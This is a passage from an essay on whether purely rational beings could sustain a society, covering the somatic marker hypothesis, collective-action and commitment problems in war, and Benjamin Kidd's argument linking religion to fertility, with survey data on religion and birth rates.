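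The Iowa group, including Bechara and Damasio, replied in 2005 in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*. The group accepted that players know more than it had thought, but said that the hypothesis is about whether an emotional signal is present, whatever the player consciously knows. It argued that the patients who understood the game and still chose badly lacked that signal, and that the students' behaviour also fitted the hypothesis because they too had chosen worse than they knew how to. On unlearning, it noted that many patients with this damage pass the card-sorting test, which requires them to give up a rule that has stopped working.

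The reply preserves the general hypothesis but makes the 1997 result much less striking. If ordinary players can say which decks are good after twenty cards, a being without gut feelings could presumably learn this the same way and play well, provided that it acted on its conclusions. A being that could keep four running totals in its head would find the game trivial. The patients who understood the game and kept losing resemble the creature in Korsgaard's argument, which works out how to get what it wants but is not moved to act. A missing feeling would explain their behaviour, but so might a fault in some other link between judgement and action.

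Critics have also challenged the experiments and the proposed role of the body. *Emotion, rationality, and decision-making* mentions doubts about whether emotions precede or follow choices in the task, and notes that healthy players differ a good deal in their strategies, which makes them an uncertain standard for judging patients. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* treats the hypothesis as a weakened revival of the nineteenth-century James–Lange theory, which holds that emotional feelings come from sensing changes in one's own body, and finds the evidence against an important role for the body overwhelming. Damasio's supporters can give up the body's role and keep the emotional signal, because he already allowed that the brain can imitate a bodily state. But sweating palms would then be less reliable evidence of that signal.

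### When feeling less pays

The patient who couldn't choose between two dates had driven to the laboratory the day before on icy roads. He calmly told Damasio that a woman ahead of him had skidded, panicked, hit the brakes and gone into a ditch. He had then crossed the same patch of ice without trouble by following the correct procedure. Damasio accepts that not feeling the normal alarm was a great advantage here.

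Baba Shiv and colleagues tested this possibility with money in *Investment Behavior and the Negative Side of Emotion* (2005). Each player had $20 and, in each of twenty rounds, could keep $1 or invest it on a coin toss. The toss returned either nothing or $2.50, so an invested dollar was worth $1.25 on average. A player who always invested would finish with $25 on average, compared with $20 for one who never did, and had only about a 13 per cent chance of finishing below $20.

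Patients with damage to brain areas involved in emotion invested in about 84 per cent of rounds, while healthy players invested in about 58 per cent. The patients finished with an average of $25.70 and the healthy players with $22.80. Healthy players became more reluctant to invest after winning or losing a round, although the odds were the same in every round.

The game can't show whether the patients reasoned better because feeling didn't get in the way, since a player who has worked out that the bet is favourable and a player who doesn't much mind losing will both invest every time. Schneider and Koenigs report that ventromedial damage makes people take more risks in general, and Elliot's bankruptcy suggests that this can go on when the odds are bad. A version of the game with a payout of $1.50 could help separate the two explanations, because investing would be a losing bet and a good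 reasoner would stop.

Even so, the healthy players did forgo money because of their feelings. Bechara and colleagues concede that patients without normal emotional reactions decide better than other people in certain tasks, and that researchers still have to find out when emotions help decisions and when they disrupt them.

The philosophers Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich (2004) doubt that emotions are a dependable guide to people's interests. In *Evolution, culture, and the irrationality of the emotions*, they argue that emotions usually depend on a person's *value structure*, the goals, norms and values stored in the mind. Anger at an insult, for example, requires some idea of what counts as an insult. People get these values from their genes, experience and culture, and values from any of these sources can be out of date. A strong inborn fear of closed spaces may have kept our ancestors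 out of deep caves, but today it keeps people out of lifts and underground trains.

Their other main example is cultural. Herders in remote places often develop codes of honour, in which a man must answer an insult with violence. Animals are easy to steal, and where the state doesn't punish thieves, a reputation for toughness protects the herd. The code can outlive the conditions that made it useful. In an experiment by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen, a large man bumped into male subjects in a corridor and swore at them. Presumably none of the subjects had a herd to protect, but most of those from honour cultures looked more angry than amused, while most of the others looked more amused than angry.

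Sripada and Stich say they don't disagree with Damasio, and the two positions are compatible. Damasio holds that markers come largely from upbringing, and says that a "sick culture", such as Germany's in the 1930s, can corrupt them in people with healthy brains. Markers can therefore speed up decisions even when they lead to bad ones. However, Sripada and Stich judge emotions by whether they raise fitness in present conditions, rather than by whether they serve what a person wants. An angry man might lose his job over an insult and still prefer to be someone who doesn't put up with insults.

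### Injured people and unemotional beings

Patients with ventromedial damage are a poor model of life without emotion, partly because they still have some. Schneider and Koenigs report that these patients feel less guilt, empathy and embarrassment than other people but more anger and frustration. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. The patients reject unfair offers more often than healthy people do, whereas a purely selfish, calculating player would accept any offer above zero.

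These patients also fall short of reason in ways that the somatic-marker hypothesis doesn't explain. Some recall things that never happened, without meaning to deceive. A patient who prefers A to B and B to C can fail to choose A over C reliably. In one experiment, patients kept choosing foods they had already eaten their fill of. Schneider and Koenigs also cite a study that links this damage to stronger authoritarian and religious fundamentalist beliefs, so weaker feelings evidently don't bring a person's beliefs closer to the evidence. Because the same patients have so many impairments, nobody can be sure that the loss of emotion wrecked their lives.

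Damage in infancy seems to be worse. One patient, J.P., whose frontal lobes had degenerated by birth, had average intelligence but lied incessantly, stole cars and was expelled from school. Other people with early damage have grown up in a similar way. This supports Damasio's view that children need working emotions to learn how to live with others, since adults with the same injury at least remember the rules. But the rest of J.P.'s brain had evolved to work with the part he was missing. A being without emotions would have evolved, or been designed, to work without them, so it might manage much better than he did.

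So the cases are most informative about the clear-sighted human. Someone who tried to become more rational by suppressing all feeling would probably become worse at planning and no better at weighing evidence. For the pure reasoner, the evidence is indirect. Damasio argues that anyone who has to choose must rank the options, which requires a standard of better and worse. In humans, feelings supply much of that standard. Hume had argued that reason alone cannot supply it, but the brain studies do not rule out a being that gets it from another source, such as fixed goals and a rule for when to stop deliberating.

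Other people also made up for much of what the patients could no longer do. Elliot had a sibling who took charge of him and, after Damasio intervened, a disability payment. EVR's doctors recorded that he had to move in with his parents. A village where everyone had the same injury could offer none of this support. It would also lack much of the guilt and loyalty that lead people to keep promises when they would gain by breaking them. The gambling task does not test this role of emotion because it has only one player.

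## Rational soldiers and the problem of commitment

The gambling task had one player, but most of what a society needs to survive takes many people. *Bayesians vs. Barbarians* (Yudkowsky, 2009) imagines the hardest case, a war between a country of reasoners and invaders who know nothing of probability theory. The invaders expect an afterlife that rewards courage, adore their leader, and burn anyone who holds back from the war effort. The reasoners see no reward in dying in battle, so each hopes that somebody else will fight. Each civilian keeps a sausage for himself, because keeping one almost certainly won't lose the war.

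In *Bayesians vs. Barbarians*, Yudkowsky rejects a common view of rationality that implies reasoners are bound to lose. He says that if this view were true, he could not in good conscience recommend rationality to the public.

### Why each soldier runs

Suppose the reasoners have an army of 10,000. Each soldier counts his own death as a loss of 1,000 and the conquest of his country as a loss of 100, and cares about nothing else. Standing firm instead of fleeing raises his risk of death by 5 percentage points and the chance of victory by 0.01 percentage points. Victory is therefore certain if all 10,000 stand and impossible if all flee.

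If the soldier stands, he loses 5 per cent of 1,000, which is 50, and gains 0.01 per cent of 100, which is 0.01. He is therefore better off by 49.99 if he flees, whatever the others do.

| Expected loss to one soldier | The other 9,999 stand | The other 9,999 flee |
|---|---|---|
| He stands | 50 | 149.99 |
| He flees | 0.01 | 100 |

Every soldier faces the same table, so they all flee and lose 100 each. If they had all stood, they would have lost only 50 each. In a *collective-action problem* like this one, all gain if all contribute, but each does better by leaving it to the others. The two-person version is the Prisoner's Dilemma. The philosopher Derek Parfit gives many examples in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), including soldiers, fishermen who overfish the sea, and commuters who would all travel faster if they all took the bus.

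The soldiers have the facts right, so better information won't help them. Loving their families won't help much either. A soldier who cares about four relatives as much as himself gains 0.05 instead of 0.01 by standing. Concern for strangers could do more. If the country has 100,000 people who would each lose 100, one soldier who stands saves them 0.01 each, or 1,000 in all. He will stand if he cares about each of them roughly a twentieth as much as he cares about himself. That is a lot to ask, since someone who cared that much would die to save twenty-one strangers. But the more compatriots he has, the less he needs to care about each. Parfit argues that a single contribution to a very large effort can make a difference, and here the benefit is small for each person but large in total.

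A selfish barbarian may stand because he expects paradise and counts death as no loss. But he has to be very confident of paradise, because if he counts death as a loss of even 1, he expects to lose 0.05 by standing, and he runs too.

### Devils and guards

Kant thought that selfish people could solve problems of this kind. He claimed that even a nation of devils could build a state if they had understanding. Each devil needs laws for his own preservation but secretly wants to exempt himself. They must arrange their institutions so that their selfish inclinations check one another and they behave in public as if they had no bad intentions. Because this doesn't require the devils to become morally better, Kant thought it must be possible. He added that if quarrels at home did not push a people to form a state, war would, since every people has a neighbour pressing on it and must defend itself.

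The seventeenth-century English philosopher Thomas Hobbes relied on a ruler strong enough to punish anyone who breaks an agreement. In the soldiers' case, the ruler orders guards to shoot deserters. Fleeing now carries an expected loss of 1,000 times the chance of being caught, so a chance of one in twenty is enough to keep a selfish soldier at his post. Parfit says that if all deserters would be shot, there may be no deserters. The guards may therefore rarely have to fire.

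The guards are devils too, and need a reason to shoot. A guard behind the lines runs less risk than a soldier, so a modest reward or penalty will move him. Keeping his rank may be reason enough for the guard's officer, and the ruler has a throne to lose. This chain can work, but the threat of death will not keep a selfish man at a post where he is certain to die. The threat also weakens when the army is losing, because the soldiers can see that the ruler will soon be unable to punish anyone.

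Somebody also has to set the system up, which Parfit points out is another collective-action problem, because everyone benefits from enforcement whether or not they helped to create it. He thinks the problem may be small in a well-organised democracy, where people mainly need to understand the situation and vote, and greater where there is no government. Kant thought that a law-governed society could only begin by force, so he did not expect the devils to start one by agreement. A village of selfish calculators that inherited a council and a constable might therefore defend itself quite well, though it would probably not have created those institutions itself.

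### Promises that stop paying

The reasoners could instead promise one another to fight. Suppose the 100,000 citizens agree to draw lots for the 10,000 places in the army. Before the draw, each has one chance in ten of losing 50, an expected loss of 5, compared with a loss of 100 if nobody fights, so even a selfish citizen would agree. But after the draw, each soldier can avoid losing 50 by running.

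This is a *commitment problem*, in which people would gain by being bound to do something that won't be in their interest when the time comes. Hobbes attributed the objection to a character he called the Foole, who asks why reason should stop a man from breaking his word when doing so benefits him. Hobbes replied that a known promise-breaker can't count on the allies he needs to stay alive. This reply works well for neighbours who will deal with each other for years, but less well for a soldier who expects to die today and so has little use for allies.

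In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier looked for a reason that would still hold in such cases. He compares two kinds of people. A *straightforward maximiser* always does whatever serves him best. A *constrained maximiser* keeps to a fair joint plan, even when he could gain by breaking it, if he expects enough others to keep to it for him to do better than if everyone went their own way. If people can tell which kind they are dealing with, they will make agreements only with constrained maximisers, who will therefore do better overall. Duncan MacIntosh, in *Two Gauthiers?*, sets out the next step, which is that once it is rational to acquire this disposition, it is rational to act on it.

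A constrained maximiser in the army stands if he expects more than half of the others to stand. If 6,000 stand, he loses 50 through the risk of death and 40 through the risk of conquest, a total of 90. He would lose only about 40 by running, but he stands because 90 is still better than the 100 that everyone loses in a general flight. If he expects only 4,000 to stand, he would lose 110 by standing, so he runs. Nobody enforces the plan, so it lasts only as long as the soldiers trust one another, and a false rumour of desertion could break the army.

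It is also unclear how 10,000 strangers could judge one another's characters. Parfit observes that a selfish person may do best by merely seeming trustworthy. Such a person would keep most of his promises to protect his reputation and break one when nobody would find out. Gauthier himself later stopped describing rational agents as constrained maximisers.

### Yudkowsky's army

Yudkowsky thinks the soldiers' table misdescribes the choice. He bases this on Newcomb's Problem, in which a very reliable predictor offers a player two boxes. The first contains $1,000. The second contains $1 million if the predictor expected the player to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Many philosophers would take both boxes, since the money is already in place, but Yudkowsky would take only the second. He reasons about voting in a similar way. If a candidate wins by 100,000 votes to 99,998, he doesn't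 think the winning voters wasted their trip, though any one of them could have stayed home without changing the result.

On this view, a soldier in effect chooses for everyone who reasons as he does. If all 10,000 reason alike and know it, he is choosing between losing 50 and losing 100, so he stands. If only some soldiers reason as he does, he stands when they make up more than half the army. Someone who thinks a choice matters only for what it causes will reply that one man's running doesn't make the others run. Philosophers have not settled this dispute.

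Yudkowsky's clearest example is a community of AIs that would rather fight than surrender, though each would rather be a civilian than a soldier. They hold a lottery, and before the draw they all rewrite their own code so that any machine selected will fight as well as it can, even if that means marching calmly to its death. They don't need guards, because afterward no machine wants to break the agreement.

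Human beings can't do this, so he recommends more ordinary measures. He thinks the pure dilemma is very rare in real life, because people have reputations to protect and most care somewhat about others. He argues that schools should not teach children that ideal reasoners betray one another, and that people should learn that deciding to run is the same as deciding that the barbarians will win. He believes ordinary people brought up this way would volunteer, since a willingness to fight seems to be built into human beings. This is plausible for clear-sighted humans, who already have attachments, but it gives a selfish reasoner no reason to enlist.

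If too few people volunteered, Yudkowsky would use a lottery backed by force. Everyone would agree in advance to give those selected a drug for extra courage and to shoot them if they ran away, because before the draw this policy offers each person the best chance of survival. The drug makes enforcement much easier, since a few guards can safely watch a man swallow a pill and he needs little watching afterwards. Yudkowsky does not defend drafts as governments have used them, and he thinks the Americans who fled to Canada to avoid fighting in Vietnam were right.

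He also expects rational soldiers to obey orders. An uncoordinated mob gets slaughtered, so unless somebody has found a better way for a group to decide, the soldiers should commit to following a captain even when they disagree with him. Their evidence that armies with unified orders do better justifies obeying even an order that makes no sense to them.

### A fundraising appeal

Yudkowsky had seen people who prized reason fail at something much easier than a war. In *Why Our Kind Can't Cooperate*, he recalls an appeal he ran for a young nonprofit, mostly among atheists, libertarians, programmers and science-fiction fans. Almost as soon as he sent it to several mailing lists, people began posting their reasons for not giving. Some questioned the organisation's mission, and others suggested different sources of money but did not offer to approach them.

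Meanwhile, donations were arriving. One person gave $111.11 and explained that he had decided to add one more of everything, down to the penny. But no donor posted support on the lists, so each saw only objections and seemed to be alone. At the synagogue Yudkowsky attended as a child, members called out their pledges from their seats, and those with objections raised them at another time.

The donors had a different problem from the soldiers. Many were willing to contribute, but they couldn't see one another, so anyone who would give only if he expected others to give would have kept his money. People can correct this without believing anything false, just by speaking up when they agree.

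The story is weak evidence that prizing reason causes such failures, because it is one man's memory of his own appeal and the critics may have been right about the organisation. Members of a synagogue also know one another and will meet again next week, whatever they believe. Yudkowsky mentions the Raelians too, a flying-saucer religion with perhaps 40,000 members, but warns that there may be a hundred failed flying-saucer cults for each famous one.

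He blames his readers' habits of treating objections as a sign of intelligence and being ashamed of strong feeling. At a conference, a queue of people pointing out errors in the speaker's slides seems normal, but a queue of people praising the talk would be alarming. He would train people to agree as well as to disagree, and have them wear uniforms on some days and dress differently on others. He says that nothing in probability theory or decision theory implies that a person shouldn't care.

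He also argues that knowing more should never make people do worse, because they can always use the strategy they would have used if they had known less. This holds for someone planning alone, but it can fail when other people respond to what that person knows or how they reason.

### The advantages of being unreasonable

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) collects cases of this kind. A stranger at the door who threatens to stab himself unless he is given $10 is more likely to get the money if his eyes are bloodshot. A voter who can't prove how he voted is safe from intimidation, which is why the secret ballot is compulsory. An old English law made it a serious crime to pay tribute to coastal pirates. Schelling concludes that it can be perfectly rational to wish oneself not altogether rational.

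In each case, someone gains by losing an option, but only if the loss is hard to reverse and the other side knows about it. Schelling describes a man who wants to pay $16,000 for a house that is worth $20,000 to him. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Paying $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, so the seller has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale. The seller could still ask the third party to cancel the bet for a small payment, so the buyer needs a third party who is hard to reach.

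Rational people can use such devices. An army that burns the bridge behind it cuts off its soldiers' retreat. If fleeing is then as dangerous as standing, the saving of 50 from fleeing disappears, and even the gain of 0.01 from standing is a reason to stand. The soldiers need no courage or false belief, but someone has to burn the bridge while the others would still agree to it.

People often can't commit themselves by removing an option, as soldiers do when they burn a bridge, and in these cases passion may have the advantage. Suppose raiders steal cattle worth 100, and getting them back would cost 150. A calculating owner gives up the cattle, and the raiders, who know he will, return every year. An owner who flies into a rage would fight at a loss, so raiders who can see his temper leave him alone. The herders' codes of honour that Sripada and Stich describe may owe part of their success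 to this deterrent effect.

Robert Frank (1989) builds a theory of the emotions on this point in *Passions Within Reason*. He thinks that in many situations people who consciously pursue their own interests fail to get what they want, much as people who try hard to be spontaneous fail. On his account, anger makes people retaliate even when it is against their interests, and guilt makes them keep promises they would gain by breaking. Others can see these tendencies and treat people accordingly, but they can trust what they see only because emotions are hard to fake.

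Frank also thinks that guilt helps people resist impatience. The gains from cheating come immediately and the damage to one's reputation comes later, so people who care too much about the present will cheat even when honesty serves them better. Guilt helps to correct this by making them feel bad at the moment of temptation. Jason Collins, in his review *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*, suggests that evolution might have added guilt instead of simply making people more patient because a strong preference for the present may be useful in some circumstances and need restraint only in others. He adds that this explanation might not be true. A reasoner who gave the future its proper weight would not need guilt to resist temptation, but he would still lack the visible sign that he could be trusted.

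The New York Review of Books describes an apparent paradox in Frank's theory, that people seem to do better for themselves when they are not trying to. Prospect's *Virtue is a grace* deals with it by separating immediate self-interest from ultimate reward. An honest person loses when he keeps a promise against his immediate interest, but gains because people who know him are willing to deal with him. The theory therefore describes what happens on average, and individual cases can go very badly. Frank opens his book with the Hatfields' massacre of some members of the McCoy family, their enemies, which did the killers no good either. Anger protects a person by deterring others, but if deterrence fails, he is still angry, and his opponents may be too.

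Schelling describes a similar danger in bargaining by letter. If each side signs an irrevocable final offer before the other's arrives, they may be bound to incompatible terms and unable to make a sale. Two proud nations could go to war in the same way.

Emotion would not always solve the soldiers' problem. Suppose standing lowers a soldier's payoff by 50, while the shame of running lowers it by 60 if everyone else stands and proportionately less if fewer do. He stands if all the others do, but runs if fewer than about five in six do. The soldiers are now in what game theorists call an *assurance game*, in which each person does best to cooperate provided that enough others do. *Emotions as strategic signals*, a 2004 critique of Frank, argues that emotions can act as commitment devices in assurance games, though not in Prisoner's Dilemmas. It treats emotions as social signals that get their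 meanings from culture and help people settle what kind of game they are in. Parading and singing together before a battle may send soldiers such signals.

In *Rational Fools* (1977), the economist Amartya Sen objects to the table's assumption that each soldier cares only about himself. He traces it to the economist Francis Edgeworth, who wrote in 1881 that self-interest alone moves every agent. Sen separates *sympathy* from *commitment*, a word he uses differently from Schelling. A soldier acts from sympathy if he helps a comrade because he can't bear to see the comrade suffer, and helping makes him better off. He acts from commitment if he helps because he thinks he ought to, even though he expects to be worse off.

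In a passage reproduced in *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006), Sen describes a person with a single ranking of options that represents his interests, his welfare, his idea of what should be done and his actual choices. Such a person may be consistent, but if he has no use for distinctions between these things he "must be a bit of a fool". Sen says that commitment neither requires reasoning nor excludes it, so he is not defending passion against reason, and his soldier could stand and fight after thinking the matter through. In *Rational Fools* he declines to argue about the proper definition of "rational".

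### Making oneself irrational

Parfit accepts much of what Schelling says but denies that it counts against reason. He imagines a robber who threatens to shoot Parfit's children one by one unless Parfit opens his safe. If he opens it, the robber will probably kill them all, because they could identify his car. If he refuses, the robber will probably kill one child to show that he means it. Parfit has a drug that makes a person very irrational for a short time. He drinks it, reels about the room, and asks the robber to kill his children because he loves them. Threats no longer affect him, so the robber can only flee.

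Parfit thinks taking the drug is rational on any plausible theory. The man who takes it still acts irrationally under its influence, and Parfit calls such cases "rational irrationality". Yudkowsky's courage drug is similar. The citizens choose it for good reasons, and the soldier who has taken it charges when it would be in his own interest to run.

Parfit also uses this distinction to answer arguments like Gauthier's. In another example, two selfish people share an island, and neither can deceive the other. One makes himself into someone who always carries out his threats, and uses a bomb to force the other to work for him. The slave escapes by making himself into someone who always ignores threats, however disastrous the result. The change is sensible because a clear-headed master won't threaten someone who will ignore him. But one day the master forgets this and demands a coconut. The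 slave refuses, and the bomb kills them both. Parfit says that it was rational to acquire the disposition and irrational to act on it. In the same way, even if it is in someone's interest to become a person who keeps promises, it doesn't follow that keeping a particular promise at a loss is rational.

Defenders of Gauthier can reply that an act should be judged as part of the disposition it belongs to. This disagreement matters less for survival than for philosophy, because the barbarians will retreat from a steady army whether or not its steadiness counts as rational. But it does affect what "governed entirely by reason" means. Parfit concedes that people who weigh their own interests at every moment can do worse than people who don't. Critics must accept that rational people can see this too, and may choose to change themselves.

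How much rational soldiers would have to give up to become committed depends on how they change. Parfit describes a writer, Kate, whose strongest desire is for her books to be as good as possible. She works until she is exhausted and depressed, though she believes that only her own happiness matters and that working so hard is therefore irrational. Without the desire she would be less happy, because her work would bore her. Kate understands this and goes on writing. A soldier could love his country in the same way, knowing that it may get him killed and that he would not want to be without it.

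Rational people could take a courage drug knowing what it did, but a change of belief is harder to maintain. Parfit imagines a man who learns that he is fatally ill and pays a hypnotist to convince him that he is healthy. The hypnotist must also make him forget the visit, because he would lose the belief if he remembered how he got it. Rational people who wanted the barbarians' faith in paradise would also have to be hypnotized and forget it, and someone would have to remember to have the next generation hypnotized.

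## Kidd's argument about future generations

The British writer Benjamin Kidd argued in *Social Evolution* (1894) that a society guided by reason would sacrifice its future, and that only religion had kept this from happening. His argument rests on the fact that people who don't exist yet can't bargain with the living. They can't reward their ancestors for having children or punish them for burning all the coal. The 10,000 soldiers, by contrast, could agree to draw lots, post guards or swallow a courage drug because everyone with a stake in the war was alive.

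By a "sanction" Kidd means whatever gives people a motive to accept a rule or a hardship. His argument, spread over three chapters, runs as follows:

1. A species can improve, or even hold its ground, only if its fitter members leave more offspring than the rest. This requires more births than food and space comfortably allow, so many individuals must fail.
2. Human societies progress in the same way. The living compete, work and suffer, and the gains go to a society that will outlast them.
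3. Reason tells each person to make the most of their own life now. The good of people centuries away carries no weight.
4. Reason therefore gives most people no sanction for the conditions of progress. It advises them to end competition, share goods equally and limit births to the number they can keep in comfort.
5. People have mostly not done this, so something must have overruled their reason. Religion did so, by supplying an "ultra-rational" sanction, one that lies beyond any test of reason or experience.
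6. Societies that keep such a religion will outlast those that lose it, and no purely rational creed can take its place.

Kidd supports the third step with an example from the writer W. H. Mallock, who asked how many workmen would refuse £200 a year for a chance of raising wages by 1 per cent over three thousand years. Mallock added that nobody gives up a scuttle of coal to make the coalfields last another generation.

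In the fifth step, Kidd imagines a visitor from another planet who sees churches and temples in every town but finds no scientist who can explain what they are for. Kidd answers that every religion tells people to put society's interests above their own and backs this with claims they can't check. Small societies enforce their customs through fear of ghosts and spirits. Buddhists expect their deeds to shape their later lives. The Religion of Humanity proposed by the French philosopher Auguste Comte, which had no god, made little headway while Mormonism grew.

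Kidd excludes every creed without a supernatural element because, he says, none has moved large masses of people. Yet in his first chapter he writes that socialism has begun to be "a kind of religion", and in the twentieth century communist parties persuaded many people to make sacrifices for future generations without promising them an afterlife. The same parties forced sacrifices on many others, so the example is imperfect, but it counts against the claim that only supernatural belief can persuade people to make such sacrifices.

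### Schopenhauer's question

Kidd feared that reasoning people would care too little about future generations. The German philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer had already suggested that they might stop having children out of too much concern for them. In a passage quoted by Christopher Janaway (2025) in *Schopenhauer and anti-natalism*, Schopenhauer asks readers to imagine that procreation is neither a need nor a pleasure, only a matter of rational reflection, and then asks, "could the human race even continue to exist?" He expects people would feel so much compassion for the coming generation that they would spare it the burden of existence, or at least refuse to impose it in cold blood.

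The argument depends mainly on compassion. On Hume's account, a pure reasoner would have no motive either to spare anyone a hard life or to have a child. Schopenhauer's imagined parents are more like the clear-sighted human, but without the desire for sex or any need for children. He also assumes they will judge life to be a burden, as he did when he called it "a business that does not cover its costs". People who are glad to be alive could feel just as much compassion and still have children.

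Schopenhauer didn't expect reason to bring humanity to an end. He thought the intellect serves the will, as claws and teeth do, and that the sex drive is stronger than any argument. In his account, the sex drive keeps people having children despite what reason tells them, a role Kidd gives to religion. Contraception has since weakened Schopenhauer's argument, because couples can satisfy the drive without having children.

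Janaway shows that Schopenhauer also rejected any general duty to remain childless. Schopenhauer thought that duties nearly always arise from agreements. He even saw some value in birth, because only a person who exists can reach the salvation of ceasing to will.

The philosopher David Benatar does believe in such a duty. His book *Better Never to Have Been* is the best-known modern case for *antinatalism*, the view that it is wrong to have children. Its main argument is that if a person exists, their pain is bad and their pleasure is good, but if they never exist, the absence of pain is good while the absence of pleasure is not bad, because nobody is deprived of it. Existence therefore always has a drawback that never existing lacks, however happy the life would have been. Benatar adds that most people underrate the suffering in their lives because they lean towards optimism. He does not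 argue that people already alive would be better off dead.

The argument depends on treating the absence of pain differently from the absence of pleasure. A critic can say that if the absence of pleasure isn't bad because nobody is deprived, the absence of pain isn't good either, because nobody is relieved. A life that will probably be happy may then be worth starting. A defender can answer that most people accept the difference, since they think it is wrong to conceive a child who would only suffer but not wrong to choose not to conceive a happy one.

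If Benatar is right, compassionate people who reasoned correctly would let their society die out and would not count this as a failure. But this would happen only if nearly everyone agreed. If the argument persuaded only half a village, the other half would have all the children, and many of those children would grow up sharing their parents' wish for a family.

### Kidd's first critics

In *Mr. Kidd's Social Evolution*, the economist John A. Hobson (1895) compared Kidd to a conjuror who takes out of a hat what he put there himself, because Kidd had defined reason to exclude feeling and then presented as a discovery that reason cannot support sacrifice. Hobson's counterexample is a mother who suffers for her children. If she chooses to do so, their good has become part of her own, and she is giving up a lesser interest for a greater one. He adds, much as Hume had, that selfish motives are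 no more rational in Kidd's sense than unselfish ones.

In the terms used earlier, Kidd's rational person is a selfish calculator and Hobson's is a clear-sighted human. Hobson's reply leaves two gaps. One is between a mother's care for her child and care for a stranger born in three hundred years. Hobson says it is in people's real interest to care for succeeding generations, but Mallock's example of the scuttle of coal suggests that few feel much for people so distant. A society can continue without that feeling if each generation raises the next, even if nobody thinks beyond their grandchildren, but it may still use up its soil.

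The other gap is that loving a child who exists doesn't give anyone a reason to have one. A couple can love their two children and see no reason to have a third. Even a purely self-interested person has some interest in other people having children, because he will depend on younger people's work when he is old, but he would prefer that his neighbours raise them.

Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, liked the book much better than Hobson did. In *The Future of Civilisation* (1894), his review for *Nature*, he called the argument about religion "quite sound", but he couldn't see where the altruism came from. Kidd held that all progress comes from selection, and that Christian Europe had grown steadily kinder and more just. Wallace pointed out that for many centuries violent men did well there, while gentle ones often entered religious houses and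 left no descendants. He concluded that the humane feelings must have evolved earlier and lain dormant. Cultural evolution offers a simpler explanation, since a childless monk can pass on his morality by teaching.

Francis Galton, a scientist and the founder of eugenics, replied to Kidd in an August 1894 article on religion, which the statistician Karl Pearson summarises in his biography of Galton. Galton agreed with Kidd that shared illusions, such as guardian gods, had once helped tribes hold together and defeat tribes that had begun to doubt. He also warned that a nation's religion is so entwined with its habits that removing it suddenly is dangerous, whatever educated people think of it. He would have worried more about the farmers who purged their customs all at once than about those who dropped one at a time.

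But Galton denied that the sanction had to be supernatural. Pearson, in *Life of Francis Galton*, quotes him as saying that the "ambitions, loves, jealousies, and hates" of nations, families and persons are strong enough to make people disregard selfish desires. This is true, but Galton added that such feelings are often roused irrationally. A society that gave up religion and made sacrifices out of hatred for its neighbours would therefore hardly be governed by reason.

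### What was wrong with the biology

Kidd's first two steps rest on bad biology. He believed that if a society relieved hardship, weaker people would survive and have children, and its members would deteriorate without limit. Wallace explained the error in his review. Suppose hardship kills the weakest in each generation, so that adults average 110 on a scale of strength on which newborns average 100. If the hardship ends, the adults will average 100, and on Wallace's account the decline stops there. Biologists still discuss whether harmful mutations build up slowly when selection relaxes, but this is a far weaker claim than Kidd's. People in countries that adopted clean water, poor relief and medicine have become healthier and live longer. Hobson noticed that Kidd approved of some of these measures, though they relax the struggle he thought essential.

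Kidd also ranked races. He put the English-speaking peoples first because of their energy, and described Black people in the United States and the West Indies as shiftless. He treated the destruction of Maori, Aboriginal Australian and Native American peoples as the result of a natural law. None of this has any scientific basis. Colonists killed many of them, took their land and brought in diseases, and no natural law required this.

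His critics held such ideas too. Hobson thought society should stop people it considered unfit from having children, through public opinion or law. Galton wanted improving the human stock to become a religion. Governments later used similar reasoning to justify forced sterilisation.

Without the biology, Kidd's argument doesn't show that a society needs poverty or fierce competition. But a society still needs each generation to bear and raise the next, and parents carry most of the burden. That leaves the narrower claim that people without a religious sanction will have too few children to keep their society going. Kidd's own example was France, which he thought cleverer and less religious than its neighbours, and whose population was falling behind theirs.

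### Do believers have more children?

Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, compares religious groups worldwide in its June 2025 report, *How the Global Religious Landscape Changed From 2010 to 2020*. Its birth figures are estimates for 2010–15, and birth rates in many countries have fallen since. A population needs about 2.1 children per woman to replace itself.

| Group | Children per woman, 2010–15 | Net change from people joining and leaving, per 100 raised in the group |
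|---|---|---|
| Muslims | 3.1 | about 0 |
| Christians | 2.7 | –11.6 |
| No religion | 1.7 | +16.7 |
| Buddhists | 1.6 | –9.8 |

People with no religion fall well short of replacement, which seems to support Kidd. But Buddhists have the fewest children of all, and Kidd named Buddhism as one of the religions with a full ultra-rational sanction. Where people live explains part of the difference between the groups, since many Buddhists live in East Asian countries where nearly everyone has small families, while many Christians and Muslims live in poorer countries where most people have large ones.

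A comparison within one country removes that difficulty. *Religion and Fertility*, a study of Finnish population registers, counted how many children people had by age 45. Women in the state church had 2.00 on average, and women with no religious affiliation had 1.63. For men the figures were 1.77 and 1.55. The gap of 0.37 for women is much smaller than the worldwide gap of one child between Christians and people with no religion. Orthodox and Catholic Finns had fewer children than members of the state church, so family size depends on more than whether people belong to a religion.

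At 1.63 children per woman, each generation is about 78 per cent as large as the one before, and about 36 per cent of the original number remain after four generations. At 2.00, about 82 per cent remain. Both rates are below replacement, which can go unnoticed for a long time. Pew Research Center points out that China's birth rate fell below replacement in the early 1990s and that its population began to shrink only three decades later.

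The Finnish figures are plain averages, so they don't show how much of the gap comes from belief. Schooling and income may explain some of it, since people who study for longer often start families later and may also be less religious. Religious change is also more common in richer countries. Pew Research Center's *Globally, 1 in 10 adults under 55 have left their childhood religion* (2025) counted people who had left the religion, or lack of one, in which they grew up. The median was 18 per cent in countries with high scores for income, schooling and life expectancy, and 3 per cent in those with the lowest scores. People tend to become less religious and have fewer children as they become more secure, so a falling birth rate need not result from lost faith.

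Religion could also raise births without a supernatural sanction. *The Association between Religiosity and Fertility Intentions Via Grandparenting* describes several routes. A church may forbid contraception or abortion, or teach that a good life includes a family. It may refuse a baptism or a wedding to people who ignore its rules, which puts their place in the community at risk. Its members may also help one another with their children. Of these, only the rules depend much on people believing something they can't check. Causation may also run the other way, since some couples start going to church when they have a child.

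### Help with the children

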